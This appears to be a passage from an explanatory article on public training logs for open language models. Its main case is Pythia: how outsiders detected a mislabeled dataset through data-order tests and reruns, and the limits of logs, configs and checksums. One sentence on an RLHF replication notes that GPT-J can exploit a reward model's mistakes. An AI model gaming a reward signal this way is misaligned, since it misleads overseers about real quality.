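Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as intended, have published smaller runs. The small Pythia run described earlier appears to be one of them. Its owner, Lev McKinney, coauthored the 2023 paper by Nora Belrose and colleagues that introduced the tuned lens. This method trains a small translator for each layer of a finished model, which turns the layer's internal state into a guess at the next token. Researchers can use these guesses to follow how a prediction forms from layer to layer. According to the log, the run took a few hours on one GPU, which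 is within reach of a student.

Sparse autoencoders, which serve a related purpose, break down a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into a few active features at a time that people can try to interpret. Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer. In 2024, Tim Lawson and colleagues instead trained one across all layers. They found that a feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, but the layer could change from token to token. Training involves a trade-off between reconstructing the activations accurately and using few features, so logs of both quantities help others choose their own settings.

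CarperAI, a research group that grew out of EleutherAI, used a W&B Report as a tutorial. The team repeated OpenAI's work on summarizing text from human feedback, using GPT-J and its own software, trlX. They first trained GPT-J on example summaries, then trained a second model to predict which summaries people prefer, and finally used reinforcement learning to raise the scores the second model gave GPT-J's summaries. The charts are useful to anyone trying the same method, but a rising score in the last stage is weak evidence of better summaries, because GPT-J can learn to exploit the second model's mistakes.

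## What public logs let outsiders check, and where they fall short

An outsider might use a public log for any of four tasks, and they differ a lot in how much else has to be public:

| Task | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Inspect a curve | A public run page or Report |
| Reuse the numbers | The full step-by-step history, and a config that explains it |
| Rerun the training | Code, config, software versions, the data in its original order and, ideally, the starting weights |
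| Prove that a log belongs to the released weights | Checkpoints, the data order, and a record the developer couldn't have changed afterward |

Inspecting a public log is the easiest check, but the owner decides which runs to show. If a lab trains a model five times and publishes only the best run, the curve is accurate but gives a false impression of how reliable the method is. Marin announces experiments before running them, which makes selective publication harder to hide.

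The right run can be hard to find even when nobody is hiding anything. Pythia, EleutherAI's suite for studying how language models learn, has eight main sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. EleutherAI trained each size once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a version with duplicate documents removed, and released 154 checkpoints per model. A March 2025 copy of the project's README, kept by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, links to a public W&B project that EleutherAI calls "messy!" and to a "rough and partial" table matching models to runs. The table covers seven of the 16 models.

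### Reusing the numbers

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Fitting one requires losses from many training runs, and old logs are a natural source of them. For *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), Leshem Choshen, Yang Zhang and Jacob Andreas gathered losses and test scores for 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. The predictions were considerably more accurate when the fits included losses from partway through training. Logs contain these intermediate losses, which papers rarely print.

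Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues had no such data for *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They wanted to check a formula that Google DeepMind had published two years earlier with its model Chinchilla:

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the rest are constants fitted to the results of the runs. DeepMind hadn't released those results, so Besiroglu and colleagues recovered them from the positions and colors of points in a figure. Their fit gave different constants. They also calculated that margins of error as narrow as DeepMind's would have required more than 600,000 runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. If DeepMind had published a small file of final losses, the same check could have been done in an afternoon.

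Some newer work reuses whole sets of checkpoints. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the three models from Ai2's repeated runs of OLMo 2 7B's final training stage. They generated text with one model and tested whether they could tell which of the three had produced it. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was 0.0014. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real connection. The experiment required no new training, but its results varied widely between samples.

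People who reuse a release are limited to what the developer saved. EleutherAI saved Pythia checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, but from step 1,000 they are 1,000 steps apart. Dahiya and Blondin (2026, *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*) needed closer spacing to study a temporary dip in performance during training, so they retrained the 160-million-weight model from scratch and published checkpoints in between, such as step 2,850. These come from a new run with a different random seed, so they can't fill the gaps in EleutherAI's own run.

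### Which data trained Pythia 2.8B?

While looking for a way to tell whether one model derives from another, Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence that EleutherAI had mislabeled a model. EleutherAI describes `pythia-2.8b-deduped` as trained on the deduplicated Pile, but its weights fit the standard Pile instead. Their October 2025 paper appears to be the first report of the error. The error matters because researchers compare the two versions of a model to learn how repeated text affects memorization, and for this size they may have been comparing two models trained on the same data.

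The test depends on the order of the training data. A model predicts text it has trained on slightly better than it otherwise would, and the advantage fades as training continues. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) gives an example from a checkpoint at 80,000 steps. Among batches the model had already trained on, its loss was lowest on the one from step 75,000, followed by those from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. A model trained on the data in a different order showed no such pattern.

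Kuditipudi and colleagues sampled 100,000 short passages from the training data and ranked them in two ways, by when they appeared in training and by how well the model predicted them. To allow for some passages being easier than others, they compared each prediction with that of a separate reference model. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. It is usually tiny, but with 100,000 passages a correlation of only about 0.05 gives a p-value near 10⁻⁶⁰. Some of their results were:

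| Model | p-value for the standard order | p-value for the deduplicated order |
|---|---|---|
| pythia-1.4b-deduped | 0.96 | 5.4 × 10⁻²³ |
| pythia-2.8b-deduped | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.91 |
| pythia-2.8b-deduped-v0 | 0.73 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷⁹ |
| pythia-12b-deduped | 0.93 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ |

"v0" is the first version of the suite, which EleutherAI retrained and replaced in April 2023 to remove inconsistencies between models. The v0 2.8B model fits the deduplicated data, as it should, so the mistake first appeared in the replacement.

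### Rerunning the start of training

In the blog post *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, an independent researcher then tested the same suspicion differently. The researcher resumed training from the published step 0 checkpoint, once on each version of the Pile, and measured which result was closer to EleutherAI's published weights. Because both runs started from that checkpoint, the random starting weights couldn't cause a difference.

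The post gives two measures of closeness. Cosine similarity treats all the weights of a model as one long arrow and compares the directions of two arrows, with 1 meaning the same direction. L2 distance is the straight-line distance between their tips. On 16 GPUs the results were:

| Training data | Cosine similarity | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Pile | 0.999994 | 2.36 |
| Deduplicated Pile | 0.999992 | 2.63 |

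The similarities look almost equal because both runs began from identical weights and had not moved far from them. The distances are easier to compare, and the standard data came about 10% closer.

As a control, the researcher repeated the test on the 70-million-weight deduplicated model, which nobody suspected of a data error. The two datasets were tied for the first few steps, but this time the deduplicated data matched better by step 1,000, with a similarity of 0.9326 compared with 0.9222 for the standard data. So the method can point to either dataset, and for this model it pointed to the expected one.

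None of the runs reproduced EleutherAI's weights exactly, and the main obstacle seems to have been rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

Each training step adds up corrections from 1,024 sequences of text. EleutherAI used 64 GPUs, so each one processed 16 sequences before the machines combined their results in one operation. With 16 GPUs, each had to process eight groups of eight sequences and keep a running total before combining. The sums are mathematically equal, but the GPUs round at different points, which leaves the weights slightly different. Those weights produce different corrections at the next step, and the gap grows. Even on the right data, the 70M model had drifted to a similarity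 of 0.93 after less than 1% of its training.

The experiments broadly support this explanation. With eight A40 GPUs and 32 groups per step, the distance on the standard data was 3.75. It fell to 2.72 with 16 groups, and to 2.36 with 16 GPUs and eight groups. But with eight larger GPUs and eight groups it fell only to 2.69, so the number of groups can't be the only factor. The type of GPU, the software version and the method of computing attention made almost no difference.

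The signal in these numbers was small. Changing how the machines divided the work moved the result by as much as 1.39, about five times the 0.27 difference between the two datasets. The case rests on consistency, since the standard data came closer in all five setups where the researcher tried both versions. The author calls this "convincing but not conclusive evidence", which seems right for the reruns alone. Together with the much stronger result from Kuditipudi and colleagues, which used the finished weights and a different method, the reruns leave little doubt about the data.

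EleutherAI staff helped with the reproduction. The public code did not make clear which of two software environments EleutherAI had originally used, and a staff member identified in the post as Stella confirmed which one it was. The author adds that EleutherAI is repairing several corrupt checkpoint files found during the reproduction, but does not mention a correction to the data label.

### Could the config have settled it?

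Reading a config that named the data would have been a much easier check. EleutherAI published such configs for other Pythia models. The config for the deduplicated 1B model gives the training data as `pile_0.87_deduped_text_document`, in a folder called `pile_deduped`. The config for the standard 12B model points to `pile_20B_tokenizer_text_document`, the same file name as in the GPT-NeoX-20B config. According to EleutherAI's README, the repository contains the config files used to train the models. The person who ran the reproduction worked from the original configs but doesn't discuss which data path the 2.8B config named.

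The README's W&B link for `pythia-2.8b-deduped` could easily have misled a careful reader, because it probably leads to the first version of the model, not the retrained one. The link opens a group called "2.7B Deduped New", and EleutherAI stopped calling this model 2.7B in January 2023. The retrained models apparently had names beginning with "v2", since the 1B and 12B configs assign their runs to W&B groups called "v2-1b-deduped" and "v2-12B". If so, someone who followed the link to check the data would have found the correct dataset, but in the log of a different training run.

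The right config would have been strong evidence, but it might not have settled the matter, because the corrupt files suggest another possible explanation. According to the post, the current repository for the *standard* 2.8B model includes one set of files with the deduplicated model's weights at every step. Another set has identical weights for every checkpoint, and these almost match the finished deduplicated model. EleutherAI may therefore have trained a model on the standard data as intended and then uploaded it under both names. If so, the config for the deduplicated run would list the deduplicated data. If the config listed the standard data, somebody probably launched the run with the wrong setting. The config could help distinguish these explanations, but only in combination with a test of the weights.

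Configs and documentation can also differ on ordinary settings. EleutherAI's README lists a learning rate of 0.0003 for the 1B models, but the config for the deduplicated 1B model has 0.00025.

### Connecting a log to the weights

A log contains numbers that somebody sent to a server, and the numbers don't show which model they came from. Ai2 used a script to merge the runs of OLMo 7B, and a similar script could just as easily write invented numbers into a new run. W&B's commit, command and hardware fields can't rule this out.

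An outsider can still check whether a log and a set of checkpoints are consistent. The checkpoint from step 64,000 should have roughly the logged loss on the next batch of data, because that is the calculation the training program did next. For a model like Pythia, with its data order public, this is cheap. Making predictions takes about two operations per weight per token, and a batch has 2.1 million tokens:

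2 × 2.8 billion × 2.1 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations

A GPU doing 100 trillion operations per second needs about two minutes to check one checkpoint and around five hours to check all 154. Repeating the whole training run would take the same GPU about 19 months.

The same check could also help identify the dataset. Some batches are harder than others, so the loss varies slightly from step to step, and the standard and deduplicated batches would produce different patterns. An outsider with the right log could calculate both patterns and see which matches. The comparison would be less exact if the log had only every tenth step, the interval set in the 1B config.

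But agreement at 154 points leaves almost all of the 143,000 steps unchecked. A forger could also calculate the losses from the checkpoints and write a log to match. The training-order test of Kuditipudi and colleagues is harder to cheat because it checks the weights for traces of the data. It found these traces even in most models that other people had trained further. The test doesn't need a log, but it needs the order of the training data, which many developers keep secret for legal or commercial reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that such developers could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

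Published test scores can be incomplete and hard to match to the exact files tested. Pythia Paths, an unsigned guide to the Pythia suite, reports that EleutherAI's main set of test results for the deduplicated 70M model covers only 27 of the model's 154 checkpoints. Those results identify each checkpoint by a branch name, which EleutherAI can later move to different files.

According to Pythia Paths, until late February 2026 the names `pythia-14m` and `pythia-31m` belonged to models trained on the deduplicated Pile, although EleutherAI had listed them as standard models. PolyPythias, a study of how much results depend on the random seed, compared them with nine other versions of each size trained on the standard Pile. At these two sizes, part of the difference between the original model and the rest could therefore come from the data rather than the seed. EleutherAI has since moved the old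 models to new names, but the documentation is still inconsistent. EleutherAI's model card *Pythia-14M-deduped* describes the model as having no version trained on the standard data, while Pythia Paths says that one now has the old name.

A developer could make the connection much stronger by logging a checksum of each checkpoint when saving it. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. EleutherAI already publishes one for the deduplicated training data. A checksum wouldn't prove how the developer trained the model, but it would have exposed a mix-up of files.

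### Closed links and damaged files

A public link can also stop working, or never work at all. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot, linked to a W&B page from one of its Pythia 12B-based models. In the discussion *can't access WandB link*, a visitor reports being unable to open it. The replies explain the model's purpose and announce newer models, but nobody mentions the link. Neptune's closure broke every Neptune link at once. Anyone comparing the OLMo 2 models depends on both Comet and W&B.

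The safest remedy is to publish the log as ordinary files alongside the weights. Open-sci-ref, a family of small reference models from 2025, comes with logs in this form. Anyone can copy and keep such files, and nobody needs an account to read them. The numbers in a log also take up very little space compared with the weights. A live W&B page is still more convenient during training, so it makes sense to use both.

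Published model files need checking too. EleutherAI's 2.8B weights were ordinary downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. An earlier pair of repositories contained the same finished model at every supposed training step, so anyone who used those files to study how the model changed during training would have found no change. Checksums and a second copy elsewhere would help with both kinds of failure.

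### Are data and code more important?

The Pythia case somewhat supports the view that logs are a minor part of an open release. Kuditipudi and colleagues found the error using the weights and the order of the data, and the later reproduction also used the code and software environment. Neither relied on a loss curve. Anyone with the data, code and weights can, in principle, produce a new log by training again, but they can't rebuild the data or the model from a log alone. If a developer will release only the log or the data in its original order, the data is more useful to someone checking the work.

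The main objection to relying on a rerun is that its log describes a new run. The 70M experiments drifted away from the original run within 1,000 steps, so a rerun can't show exactly what happened at step 90,000 the first time. Rerunning costs far more than saving the numbers did. A release of the final code and data also usually leaves out failed attempts. EleutherAI trained its standard 1B model in a different number format from the others because, in the usual one, the loss jumped late in training and never recovered. The README covers this in half a sentence. A log of the failed run would show when the loss jumped and whether there was any warning, which another team would need to know to catch the problem earlier.
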